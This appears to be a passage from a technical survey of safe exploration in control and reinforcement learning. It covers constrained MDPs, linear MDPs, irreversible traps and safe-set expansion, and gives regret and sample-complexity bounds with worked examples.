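In one dimension, the controller can bring the expected next state back within its limits from any state, as long as $b$ is not zero. A truncated controller relies on this every time it makes a correction. Many systems with more states don't allow it. Consider a drone with position $p$ and velocity $v$:

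$$p_{t+1} = p_t + v_t, \qquad v_{t+1} = v_t + u_t + w_t .$$

The input changes the velocity first and the position one step later. If the position is 8 and the velocity is 3, the next position will be 11, and no input can keep it within a limit of 10.

With Gaussian noise, this can happen under any controller, so none can guarantee the limit, even with full knowledge of the system. The drone does best by choosing its input so that the expected position two steps later is zero. The position then equals an earlier value of the noise, and it exceeds 3 in absolute value on 0.27% of steps. Limiting the expected next state removed the effect of the noise in one dimension, but it doesn't here because the noise that determines the next position has already entered the velocity.

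One could limit the expected position two steps ahead instead. The drone can always satisfy this limit but could still crash on the next step. A chance constraint also has a clear meaning, but it permits a certain rate of crashes. With bounded noise, the designer can require the drone to stay within the set of positions and velocities from which it can always recover, but Gaussian noise eventually carries it out of any bounded set. Schiffer and Janson conclude that safety has no clear definition for such systems under unbounded noise, so the difficulty arises in stating the problem, before any proof begins.

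Even when recovery in one step is possible, free exploration may not provide enough information in more than one dimension. For example, suppose two rooms have one heater each, and only the first room gets close to its temperature limits. The corrections vary the first heater's input, but the second heater's input remains a fixed linear function of the temperatures, so the learner can't identify the second heater's effect from these data.

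Schiffer and Janson expect free exploration to work if there are as many inputs as states, $A$ and $B$ are invertible and diagonalizable, and the noise is large compared with the limits in every direction. They also expect their $T^{2/3}$ result to extend to higher dimensions. They outline the arguments but do not give proofs.

### A model that cannot match the system

The confidence sets in these proofs can contain the true system only if the learner's model can represent it. Otherwise the model is misspecified. *Nonasymptotic Regret Analysis of Adaptive Linear Quadratic Control with Model Misspecification* (Lee, Rantzer and Matni, 2024) analyses the regret of adaptive linear quadratic control in this case.

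The problem can arise even when the true system is exactly linear. Suppose that $a = 1$ and $b = 0.9$, but the learner assumes $b = 1$ and estimates only $a$. Without constraints, its estimate of $a$ settles at 1.067 and its gain at 0.675, while the best gain is 0.647. The average cost is 0.0023 above the optimum. This excess adds up to about 23 over 10,000 steps, which is less than $\sqrt{T} = 100$, but it reaches 230,000 over 100 million steps, when $\sqrt{T}$ is only 10,000. The $\sqrt{T}$ rate therefore fails in the long run, although the failure may not be visible in a short run.

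The effect on safety appears sooner. With limits of ±0.5 on the expected next state, the learner's estimate of $a$ would settle at about 1.07. From a state of 3, the learner would apply −2.71 to bring the expected next state to 0.5, but the true expected next state would be 0.56, which exceeds the limit. More data would make this worse, because the confidence set would shrink around the wrong parameters and the safety margin would shrink with it.

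A permanent margin could restore safety. In this example, allowing for an error of 0.02 in each parameter covers the mismatch at every state where the learner makes corrections. By the earlier estimate of how caution affects cost, this margin would add about 0.016 per step, roughly seven times as much as the wrong gain adds. The learner could avoid both increases by estimating $b$ as well. If the mismatch came from a nonlinear term instead, no linear model would remove it, and the learner would need a bound on that term to set a safe margin.

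## How much survives in reinforcement learning with finite states or linear features?

Optimism about rewards and scaling back towards a known safe choice both carry over to Markov decision processes (MDPs), the standard model of reinforcement learning. With them, a learner can obey a safety limit throughout and still have regret of order $\sqrt{K}$ over $K$ episodes. But the proofs assume that the environment resets after every episode and that the learner already knows a safe policy or, for stricter limits, a safe action in every state.

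### A limit per episode or a limit at every step

At each step of a Markov decision process (MDP), the learner sees the state, picks an action, receives a reward and moves to a random next state whose distribution depends only on the current state and action. An episodic MDP restarts after $H$ steps, either in a fixed state or in one drawn from a fixed distribution. $S$ is the number of states and $A$ the number of actions. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state at each step. Regret is the expected total reward of the best safe policy minus that of the learner's policy, summed over all episodes.

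*DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) uses media streaming as a test case. A base station sends packets to a device that can store up to 20 of them, so the state is one of 21 buffer levels. At each of an episode's ten steps, the station chooses a fast service, which delivers a packet with probability 0.9, or a slow one, which delivers it with probability 0.1. The learner tries to keep the buffer from emptying, but it may use the fast service at most five times per episode on average.

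An MDP with a limit like this on the expected total cost per episode is called a constrained MDP. The limit doesn't restrict individual episodes, so a policy that flips a coin at the start and then uses the fast service either ten times or never would satisfy it. If the cost counted crashes, a limit of 0.01 would allow a crash in one episode out of 100.

A per-step limit is stricter because each action's cost must be below the limit. The learner also has to know more at the start, since a policy that is safe on average doesn't help in a state where its action exceeds the limit.

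### Optimism about the limit leads to violations

In LQR, describing a policy by its covariance matrix made the cost and the variance limits linear. The occupancy measure has the same effect in an episodic MDP. It consists of the probabilities $q_h(s,a)$ that the learner is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$. If $r$ and $c$ are the rewards and costs, $p$ the transition probabilities and $\tau$ the limit, the best policy solves

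$$\max_{q \ge 0}\; \sum_{h,s,a} q_h(s,a)\,r_h(s,a) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{h,s,a} q_h(s,a)\,c_h(s,a) \le \tau ,$$

$$\sum_a q_h(s,a) = \sum_{s',a'} p_{h-1}(s \mid s',a')\,q_{h-1}(s',a') ,$$

with the starting distribution fixing the probabilities at step 1. This is a linear programme. Its solution may require a policy that randomises. With a single step, a limit of 0.5, and a choice between an action with reward 1 and cost 1 and one with neither, the best policy flips a coin.

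Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, analyse a learner that doesn't know the rewards, costs or transition probabilities. Before each episode, their algorithm OptCMDP picks the most favourable values of all three from the confidence set and uses the best policy for them. Because the algorithm is optimistic about costs too, the true optimal policy always appears to be allowed, and the usual proof that optimistic algorithms learn quickly still applies. The learner doesn't need to know a safe policy in advance, but the policies it picks can exceed the true limit. Its regret and total violation are both of order $\sqrt{K}$.

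This total counts every excess in full. Efroni and colleagues also give faster algorithms that penalize cost with a weight adjusted after each episode, but they bound only the net violation for these algorithms. A learner that exceeds the limit by 1 in half of its episodes and stays 1 below it in the other half has a net violation of zero.

### Adding pessimism about cost

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, avoid violations by combining optimism about reward with pessimism about cost. Their algorithm, OptPess-LP, assumes that the learner knows a safe policy and that policy's expected cost $c_0$, which must be strictly below the limit. Write $\zeta_0 = \tau - c_0$ for its slack. Before each episode, the learner does the following:

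1. Estimate rewards, costs and transition probabilities from past episodes, and compute an error allowance for each action in each state. The allowance shrinks like one over the square root of the number of times the learner has tried that action there.
2. Add the allowance to the estimated costs. Add $1 + 4H/\zeta_0$ times the allowance to the estimated rewards.
3. If the safe policy's cost under these raised costs is still at or above $(\tau + c_0)/2$, use the safe policy.
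4. Otherwise, use the policy with the highest raised reward among those whose raised cost is at most $\tau$.

In the streaming example, Bura and colleagues start from a safe policy that uses the fast service once per episode on average, so $\zeta_0 = 4$ and the reward bonus is 11 times the allowance.

The bonus has to be this large because the best policy may not pass the test in step 4. Suppose its true cost is 5, the allowance over an episode is 0.5, and the estimated cost could be another 0.5 too high. The policy can then appear to cost 6 after step 2. If the data already cover the safe policy well, a mixture that uses the best policy with probability 0.8 and the safe policy otherwise appears to cost $0.8 \times 6 + 0.2 \times 1 = 5$ and passes the test. This mixture corresponds to a scaled-back action in the bandit. It loses at most 20% of an episode's maximum reward of 10, or 2. The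 best policy's bonus is 5.5, of which 0.5 covers a possible error in its estimated reward. The remaining 5 adds $0.8 \times 5 = 4$ to the mixture's predicted reward, which is more than the 2 it can lose.

The policy the learner picks therefore has a predicted reward at least as high as the true optimum, and all regret after the initial phase comes from prediction errors for the policies the learner uses. Liu and colleagues compare this to adaptive control under a fixed controller. The predictions for the current policy become accurate, even though the estimated transition probabilities may never become accurate everywhere.

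The bounds below omit logarithmic factors and terms that don't grow with $K$. The OptCMDP bound takes the form that Liu and colleagues give.

| Algorithm | Starting knowledge | Violation | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP | none | order $\sqrt{K}$ | $H^2\sqrt{S^3AK}$ |
| OptPess-PrimalDual | cost of some safe policy | net total bounded | $(H^3/\zeta_0)\sqrt{S^3AK}$ |
| OptPess-LP | safe policy and its cost | none | $(H^3/\zeta_0)\sqrt{S^3AK}$ |
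| DOPE | safe policy and its cost | none | $(H^3/\zeta_0)\,S\sqrt{AK}$ |

Compared with OptCMDP, OptPess-LP avoids violations at the price of a factor $H/\zeta_0$ in the regret bound, which is 2.5 in the streaming example.

OptPess-PrimalDual, also by Liu and colleagues, is for a learner that knows how much slack some safe policy has but not which policy it is. The learner starts with an extra margin below the limit and reduces it over time, which keeps the total violation below a constant however long the run is. This is again a net total, so small margins in later episodes can offset large violations at the start. For example, if a learner exceeds the limit by 1 in each of its first ten episodes, 1,000 episodes at 0.01 below the limit bring the total back to zero.

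### The cost of starting cautiously

Slack also determines how long the learner must repeat the safe policy before it can try anything else. For OptPess-LP, the bound on this phase is of order $H^4S^3A$ divided by the smaller of $\zeta_0$ and $\zeta_0^2$. In the streaming example, the bound is about 46 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Bura and colleagues implemented the algorithm and found that it kept choosing the safe policy for long stretches and that its regret grew in proportion to $K$. They attribute this to the algorithm's pessimism about cost, which discourages the exploration that would make the pessimism unnecessary.

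Their own algorithm, DOPE, adds optimism about the transition probabilities. It keeps the raised costs and the reward bonus, but it evaluates policies under the most favourable transition probabilities in the confidence set instead of the estimated ones, which makes it easier for a policy to pass the cost test. A policy that passes still meets the cost limit under the true probabilities, because the raised costs include an allowance at least as large as any increase in expected cost from moving from the favourable probabilities to the true ones.

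DOPE must run the safe policy for about the first $S^2AH^4/\zeta_0^2$ episodes, or 550,000 in the streaming example. Its regret bound also becomes useful only after about 550,000 episodes. No episode can lose more than 10, so regret over $K$ episodes is never more than $10K$, and DOPE's bound is above that until then.

Neither DOPE nor OptPess-LP violated the limit in simulations of media streaming and a three-state problem, averaged over 20 runs. DOPE's regret at first grew in proportion to $K$, then slowed to a square-root rate at a point where OptPess-LP had still not explored enough. OptCMDP learned fastest on the streaming problem but had large violations. Starting DOPE from a less cautious safe policy reduced its regret slightly.

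### How much more data exact safety needs

Sometimes only the final policy has to be safe, for example when the learner practises in a simulator. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, determine how many simulated steps the learner needs to find such a policy. Episodes have no fixed length. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the learner discounts a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, so the total discounted reward is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$.

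Under relaxed feasibility, the final policy may be worse than the best one by $\varepsilon$ and may also miss the limit by $\varepsilon$. Under strict feasibility, it must meet the limit exactly. The numbers of samples are of order

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2} \;\;\text{(relaxed)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2\zeta^2} \;\;\text{(strict)},$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $\zeta$ is the largest slack that any policy has. Vaswani and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do better in the strict case. The relaxed bound equals the known optimum for MDPs without any constraint, so a limit that the policy may miss slightly adds almost nothing to the data requirement.

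The extra factor comes from uncertainty about the cost. Suppose the learner knows a policy's expected cost only to within $\varepsilon'$ and the limit binds. To be certain of meeting the limit, it must switch to the policy with slack $\zeta$ with probability about $\varepsilon'/\zeta$. This can lose that fraction of the maximum total reward $1/(1-\gamma)$, or $\varepsilon'/((1-\gamma)\zeta)$, so keeping the loss within $\varepsilon$ requires $\varepsilon' \le \varepsilon(1-\gamma)\zeta$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $\zeta = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the learner must estimate the cost to within 0.01 instead of 0.1, which takes 100 times as many samples. For a problem with 21 states and two actions, that means about 420 million samples instead of 4.2 million, ignoring constants.

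The algorithm is the same under strict and relaxed feasibility, except for the limit it plans with. It solves a sequence of ordinary MDPs with a penalty on cost, raising the penalty when the resulting policy breaks the limit and lowering it when the policy's cost is below the limit. It then mixes all the policies. The learner tightens the limit slightly under strict feasibility and loosens it under relaxed feasibility.

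*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) finds the same dependence on $1/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ under strict feasibility for long-run average reward. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) gives a bound under relaxed feasibility that is larger by a factor of $d$ when there are $d$ constraints.

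*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) replaces the simulator with episodes in the real environment. Its sample complexity bounds are of order $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ for relaxed feasibility and $SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ for strict feasibility. In the streaming example, never using the fast service gives a slack of 5, so strict feasibility takes about four times as much data as relaxed feasibility. These guarantees still apply to the final policy, and the learner may exceed the limit during learning, because the proof starts from bounds on regret and violation over that period.

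The 2026 paper points out that the strict lower bound also applies to learners in a real environment. Suppose every policy a learner uses over $K$ episodes is safe and its regret is $C\sqrt{K}$. A policy that picks one of these $K$ policies at random is also safe, and it falls short of the optimum by $C/\sqrt{K}$ on average. The learner therefore finds a safe policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best after $C^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, and the lower bound then implies that $C$ must grow at least like $1/\zeta$ on the hardest problems. So in constrained MDPs the inverse slack apparently has to multiply the square root, which the bandit results had left open.

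### Safe actions in a linear MDP

Counting visits to each state is impossible when there are too many states. A linear MDP makes learning possible by describing each state and action with a known vector $\phi(s,a)$ of $d$ features. Rewards, costs and transition probabilities are all linear in these features:

$$r_h = \theta_h^\top\phi(s,a), \qquad c_h = \gamma_h^\top\phi(s,a), \qquad p_h(s' \mid s,a) = \mu_h(s')^\top\phi(s,a) ,$$

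where the learner doesn't know $\theta_h$, $\gamma_h$ or $\mu_h$. In the simplest case the features are probabilities that add up to one. An action with features $(0.7, 0.3)$ then has the same expected reward, expected cost and distribution of next states as choosing between two basic options with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. The expected future reward of an action is also linear in its features, so the learner can estimate it by least squares from $d$ unknown numbers per step, however many states there are.

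*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang, 2021) adds a limit on the cost of each step. The learner knows a safe action in every state and the cost of that action. Before each episode, the algorithm, SLUCB-QVI, works backwards from the last step. At each step it verifies which actions are safe for every cost vector in the confidence set, and estimates their total future reward assuming it will also choose verified actions later. During the episode, it takes the verified action with the highest estimate plus bonus.

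This is optimism over the pessimistic set, as in Safe-LTS and its relatives, and the enlarged bonus has nearly the same form. The factor was $1 + 2r^\top x_*/c$ in the bandit. Here it is

$$\kappa = 1 + \frac{2H}{\tau - \tau_h(s)} ,$$

where $\tau_h(s)$ is the cost of the safe action. The best reward has become $H$, the most that an episode can yield, since a cautious choice now can reduce all later rewards. In the experiments, episodes had three steps and the limit was 0.5, so $\kappa$ was at least 13.

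The regret is of order $\kappa\sqrt{d^3H^3T}$, where $T = KH$ is the total number of steps. Apart from the factor $\kappa$, this is the rate of the unconstrained algorithm that SLUCB-QVI builds on. If the learner doesn't know the safe action's cost, it can estimate the slack by repeating that action. With a slack of 0.4 and 10,000 episodes, this takes about 920 to 3,700 repetitions.

In simulations with five features and 10,000 episodes, SLUCB-QVI never violated the limit. Amani and colleagues also ran the unconstrained algorithm with a multiple of the cost subtracted from the reward, and it did violate the limit. A larger multiple led to fewer violations but also less reward.

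### When the features leave gaps

The theorem requires the features of the available actions in each state to be star-convex around the safe action, for the same reason as in bandits. This excludes ordinary finite MDPs. A finite MDP is a linear MDP with one feature per state-action pair, so each action has its own direction in feature space, and no available action has features between that action's and the safe action's.

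Amani and colleagues remove this requirement by letting the learner randomise and limiting only the expected cost of its choice at each step. The regret is of the same order, but individual actions may exceed the limit, as in the bandit of Pacchiano and colleagues.

Gaps also complicate the regret proof. The learner estimates future rewards from data that also determine which later actions it considers safe, so the proof needs an error bound that holds for every value estimate the data could produce. Amani and colleagues take this bound from earlier analyses, including one of a learner that may use all actions. For that learner, a small change in the estimates changes the value of the best action only a little. With a safety test, an arbitrarily small change can add an isolated action to the verified set or remove it, and the value jumps. Star-convexity and slack together prevent such jumps,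 because the learner can always move slightly towards the safe action instead of dropping an action altogether. Applying the earlier bound to a safe learner requires an argument of this kind.

*Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints* (2025) covers non-convex feature sets. Its analysis uses the difference between an action's features and those of the safe action. The upper bound on the action's extra cost exceeds the true extra cost by at most twice the error allowance for that difference. The learner can therefore verify an isolated action that is 0.1 below the limit once the allowance is below 0.05. It needs no intermediate actions if other safe actions provide enough information about the same features. If they don't, no method can verify the isolated action without trying it.

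An action can also be within its own limit but lead to a state where no action is safe. Amani and colleagues rule this out by assuming a known safe action in every state. The regret bound in *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (2023) includes the largest uncertainty over the next states that an action can lead to. It also has factors of inverse slack, and further allowances reduce that slack, so the bound becomes large when the safe choice is close to the limit.

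If occasional violations are acceptable, the learner can explore more boldly. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints* (2023) presents LSVI-AE, which explores aggressively at the start to be safe and efficient for most of the rest of the run. Its regret is of order $\sqrt{d^3H^4K}$, and its total violation is of order $H\sqrt{dK}$ when costs are linear. With five features, three steps per episode and 10,000 episodes, the total violation is about 670 over 30,000 steps, ignoring constants.

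The paper also proves a lower bound of order $\sqrt{HK}$ on the violation. If the theorem that SLUCB-QVI has zero violations holds, this lower bound must come from problems that don't meet the theorem's assumptions. Those assumptions, known safe actions and star-convex features, therefore affect what a learner can achieve.

### What restarts contribute

In all of these episodic problems, a poor policy can add only a limited amount to the regret. If rewards are at most 1 and an episode has ten steps, using a bad policy for 100 episodes loses at most 1,000. Regret in LQR has no such limit. If the learner applies a gain that gives a closed-loop factor of 1.5, the state grows by a factor of 58 in ten steps and by about $4 \times 10^{17}$ in 100.

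Restarts also make it safe to change policy. In LQR, an abrupt switch between two safe controllers could break a limit, but in an episodic MDP each policy begins from the starting state for which the learner verified it. The learner can therefore switch directly to a completely different policy between episodes. It can also return to the known safe policy before any episode, with the same expected cost as before.

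An LQR learner relies on stability instead. Under the best gain in the example, less than 0.01% of the original state remains after ten steps. The effect of past states fades without a restart, but only while the learner uses stabilizing gains.

Finite MDPs without restarts also need a substitute. Efroni and colleagues discuss a method by Zheng and Ratliff for safe learning in one continuous run. It assumes that the MDP is ergodic (roughly, the learner keeps returning to every state whatever policy it uses), that the initial policy is safe, and that the learner knows the transition probabilities. Even so, its regret is of order $T^{3/4}$, according to Liu and colleagues, compared with $\sqrt{K}$ for learners that don't know the transition probabilities but can restart.

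## Why do the guarantees fail in general reinforcement learning?

In an MDP without restarts, a single untried action can give every safe learner regret proportional to $T$. Suppose a learner knows an action that gives a reward of 0.5 per step and leaves the state unchanged. It doesn't know whether a second action leads to a reward of 1 per step forever or to an unsafe state it can never leave.

A learner that must stay safe for the whole run with probability 95% has at most a 5% chance of ever trying the second action. This is true even in the good world, because the two worlds look the same until the learner tries that action, as with the two isolated actions in the bandit. Its expected regret in the good world is therefore at least $0.475\,T$, or 4,750 over 10,000 steps.

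In the bandit, the bound held only because the safety limit stopped the learner from trying the unknown action a few times, which would have added little regret. With a trap, regret grows in proportion to $T$ even if safety doesn't matter. Suppose the trap gives no reward and the learner first tries the unknown action at step $t$. Its regret is $0.5\,t$ in the good world and $0.5\,(T-t)$ in the bad one. These add up to $0.5\,T$, so the regret is at least $0.25\,T$ in one of the two worlds. An optimistic learner tries the action at once and does badly in the bad world, while a pessimistic one never tries it and does badly in the good world. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

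### What stable linear systems rule out

In a linear system, as in the linear bandit, a learner can use small inputs to learn how the system responds to large ones. In the nonlinear case, two systems could respond identically to every input up to 1 and differently to an input of 5. For example, a pipe that bursts above a certain pressure may behave like a stronger pipe below it.

Errors also fade in a stable linear system, so a single poor input adds a fixed amount to the regret, however long the run. In the trap, regret grows by 0.5 at every step after a single poor action.

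Finally, the learner can return to its known safe controller after an experiment, as long as it changes controllers gradually. It can therefore repeat a small experiment until the noise averages out.

Even when recovery is possible, it can be slow. *REGAL* (2012) measures the delay by the one-way diameter, which is roughly the expected number of steps from the worst state to the best one. A trap is the limiting case, in which recovery takes forever. For $S$ states, $A$ actions and any $d$, every learner has regret of at least order $d\sqrt{SAT}$ after $T$ steps on some MDP with a one-way diameter of at most $d$. With 10 states, two actions and a million steps, this bound is about 45,000 for $d = 10$ and 450,000 for $d = 100$, ignoring constants.

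### Keeping a way back

Many nonlinear environments still have enough structure for some safe exploration. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) defines safety as the ability to return. The learner has a belief, which is a probability distribution over possible Markov decision processes (MDPs). An exploration policy is safe at level $\delta$ if a learner recalled at a random time can get back to its home state with probability at least $\delta$.

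A single return policy has to work for the whole belief. Suppose the way back from some state is to the left in half the possible worlds and to the right in the other half, and a wrong turn leads to a dead end. A way back exists in every world, but the learner has only a 50% chance of choosing it.

Deciding whether any policy meets this requirement is NP-hard in general. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that standard planning methods can check. They evaluate policies under the average transition probabilities and subtract a penalty for uncertainty about those probabilities. In their grid-world tests, the penalty was about twice as large as necessary, which made the learner overly cautious.

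They also simulated a rover on a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars for 15,000 steps. The rover could drive down steep slopes but not back up. Without a safety constraint, it soon got stuck in a crater. With one, it learned more about the terrain:

| Safety level | Reduction in the entropy of the terrain model |
|---|---|
| none | 3,214 |
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |

The two-world argument doesn't apply here because the rover can learn about a move before making it. It measures heights from a distance and starts with terrain data from orbit. But the safety level is a probability under the learner's belief, so it is unreliable if the belief is wrong. Moldovan and Abbeel also give no regret bound.

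### Extending a safe set through smoothness

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, assume that the learner knows where each action leads but not which states are safe. Every state has an unknown safety value that must stay above a threshold, and nearby states have similar values. The learner starts in a small set of states that it knows to be safe. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, repeats the following steps:

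1. Compute a lower bound on the safety value of each state in the current set.
2. Find all states close enough to the set that smoothness guarantees their safety.
3. Of these, add only the states that the learner can reach from the set and return from, without passing through a state that might be unsafe.
4. Among the states whose measurement could enlarge the set, go to the most uncertain one by a safe path and measure its safety value.

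Suppose the threshold is 0 and the safety value changes by at most 0.2 per metre. If the lower bound at some state is 0.9, every state within 4.5 metres is safe. If the lower bound is 0.1, this distance is only 0.5 metres. Unlike in a linear system, a measurement gives information only about nearby states, so the learner has to move outwards gradually.

Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the learner never enters an unsafe state and eventually finds every state that any algorithm could verify as safe from the same starting set, up to a tolerance $\varepsilon$. The bound on the number of measurements grows with the number of safely reachable states and at least as fast as $1/\varepsilon^2$.

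In a simulation on a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars, SafeMDP explored more than 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 iterations. A version that ignored the need to return got stuck quickly. A version that only ensured it could return, without checking slopes, attempted an unsafe move. The theorem requires error bounds of more than 480 standard deviations for a 5% failure probability, but the experiment used 1.4, so its bounds were meant to ensure safety at each iteration rather than over the whole run.

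*Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (2020) extends the same idea to random transitions. The learner starts from a safe set in which every state can be reached from every other, and the paper proves that the learner can return from the states it adds.

### Unknown nonlinear dynamics

SafeMDP depends on being able to travel to the exact state it wants to measure. A learner that doesn't know the dynamics can't count on this. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, solve this problem for systems of the form

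$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k) + \eta_k ,$$

where $f$ is unknown but smooth, the noise $\eta_k$ is bounded, and the limits on state and input are known. The learner has a single continuous run without restarts.

The learner fits a Gaussian process to the data, which gives an estimate of $f$ and an error bound at every state and input. Many functions are consistent with these bounds. The learner looks for a policy that stays within the limits and ends in a known safe set under every such function, and that reaches a state with a large error bound under at least one.

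The learner gains information whether or not it reaches the uncertain state. If its actual path stays close to the planned one, it passes near that state and takes a measurement there. If the path deviates by more than noise could explain, the model must have been wrong somewhere along it, and the data improve the model there.

How far a path can deviate depends on whether errors fade. Suppose one step can multiply the difference between two states by at most $L$, the model is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$ everywhere, and there is no noise. After $h$ steps, the actual path is then at most

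$$\varepsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{h-1})$$

from the planned one. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $L = 1.2$, this is 0.26 after 10 steps but about 450 after 50 steps. With $L = 0.382$, as in the LQR example, it never exceeds 0.017. Prajapat and colleagues point out that a stabilizing controller in LQR corresponds to $L < 1$, where their bounds grow only polynomially with the planning horizon instead of exponentially.

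The learner must start with a safe set and a controller that keeps the state inside it under every dynamics model not yet ruled out. It must also be able to steer from any state in this set to any other. The SageDynX algorithm always has a verified plan for returning to the safe set, though it does not have to return between experiments. It stops exploring when the reward it can guarantee is close to the highest reward not yet ruled out.

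With high probability, the learner stays within the limits throughout and finds a nearly optimal policy after a finite number of samples. This policy is guaranteed to be nearly optimal only among those the learner could reach from its known safe policies by gradual changes, without passing through an unsafe one. For example, suppose a car can clear a ditch at high speed but would fall in at any moderate speed. The fast policy is safe, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the learner will find it.

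The number of samples depends on how smooth $f$ is. Prajapat and colleagues compare two standard assumptions. The squared exponential kernel assumes that $f$ is extremely smooth, while the Matérn kernel allows rougher functions, with smoothness set by a parameter $\nu$. The table below gives the order of each bound for $n$ state dimensions and accuracy $\varepsilon$, ignoring the noise level and other constants. The last two columns are for six dimensions and $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

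| Functions | Lower bound | Upper bound | Lower, example | Upper, example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential | $\varepsilon^{-2}(\log 1/\varepsilon)^{n/2}$ | $\varepsilon^{-2}(\log 1/\varepsilon)^{2n}$ | 1,200 | 2.2 million |
| Matérn, $\nu = 5/2$ | $\varepsilon^{-2 - n/\nu}$ | larger gap | 25,000 | – |

The two bounds for the squared exponential kernel differ only by logarithmic factors, but in six dimensions these factors are large. The proof of the lower bounds uses a system in which the next state depends only on the input, so finding the best policy means finding the maximum of an unknown function. The lower bounds therefore measure how hard it is to learn a smooth function and don't show how much difficulty the safety constraints add.

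In simulations with a drone and a racing car, SageDynX had about a tenth of the regret of either a learner that never updated its model or one that explored before optimising its performance.

### Agents that must try everything

The methods above avoid traps by leaving some actions untried. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies an agent that can't do this because it must be asymptotically optimal in every computable environment. An agent is asymptotically optimal if its expected future reward approaches the best achievable from its current situation. This requirement is much weaker than sublinear regret, because an agent stuck in a trap meets it once it does as well as any agent could from inside the trap.

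Even asymptotic optimality, a weak goal, forces the agent to keep trying everything. Suppose the agent tries some sequence of actions ten times and never again, although it keeps getting the opportunity. Some computable environment looks the same until the eleventh try, then gives the highest reward forever. The agent would behave the same way there and miss that reward, so it would not be asymptotically optimal.

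It must therefore try the sequence infinitely often. If each try has at least a 0.1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 5,000 tries is below 1%, and in the long run destruction is certain. The agent can avoid this only by losing access to the dangerous actions, which Cohen and colleagues call being incapacitated. Their theorem assumes that the true environment doesn't offer rewards close to the maximum forever. They prove a slightly weaker version for agents that are asymptotically optimal only on average over time.

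The theorem applies only if the agent must treat every computable environment as possible at the start. An LQR learner assumes that its environment is linear, so it never has to try an enormous input to find out whether that input leads to a permanent reward.

A Bayesian agent can also stop exploring if it considers the remaining possibilities unlikely enough. In one of the paper's examples, a safe action gives a reward of 0.5 per step. A risky action gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but the agent initially assigns a probability of one half to that time never coming. After a failed try at step 100, that probability has risen to at least 99%. With a discount factor of 0.9, another try is then worth at most 0.455, less than the safe action's 0.5, so the agent stops. This is sensible, but the agent is no longer asymptotically optimal, because the risky action might have started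 to give rewards later.

Caution can also cause linear regret where exploration would be safe. *Evolving Robustness--Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026) describes a learner whose safe action reveals nothing about which world it is in. Another action gives up one step's reward but leads to a state that reveals the world, and the learner can still choose the safe reward from there. A learner that always plans for a fixed pessimistic quantile of its belief may choose the safe action every time, so its belief never changes. This regret comes from the learner's rule, whereas in the two-world argument it comes from the environment.

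### Settling for what is safely reachable

One way to get a meaningful guarantee, used in both SafeMDP and SageDynX, is to compare the learner only with what it could reach safely from its starting knowledge. By this standard, a learner that stays with the known action in the two-world example has zero regret, even though it gets only half of the reward available in the good world.

The guarantee is therefore less useful when the starting set is small. If a ring of unsafe ground surrounds the rover's starting area, the learner can map everything inside the ring and satisfy the theorem without learning anything about the terrain outside. More data from inside the ring doesn't help unless the rover can see across it.

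### Using prior policies and models

Prior knowledge can rule out one of the two worlds. Engineers might know from a simulator that the untried action is safe, or give the learner a policy that performs well without using that action. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) analyses learning from a safe prior policy in repeated episodes. It splits each episode's regret into a part related to the safe prior and a part from learning in a modified planning problem. The proof also requires reliable error bounds on the model and smooth rewards and dynamics.

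According to *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), two recent safe methods that work without outside help assume that the learner restarts periodically, observes the safety costs, and knows a policy that satisfies the constraints with slack. The episodic guarantees in the previous section relied on similar assumptions. The paper adds that these methods' regret bounds, when applied to the risk of catastrophe, only make the average risk per step go to zero. The total risk can still be large. For example, if the risk at step $t$ were $1/\sqrt{t}$, it would average only 2% over 10,000 steps, but a catastrophe would be practically certain.

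A learner can also do nothing when the input is unfamiliar. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) studies bandits in which a single action can do unlimited harm but the learner may abstain. The paper proves two impossibility results about when caution is necessary and what it can achieve. It also gives a cautious algorithm with sublinear regret for any fixed distribution of inputs. This works in a bandit because abstaining doesn't affect later inputs, but in general reinforcement learning it can affect later states, as when a drone stops steering in mid-air.

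### Asking for help

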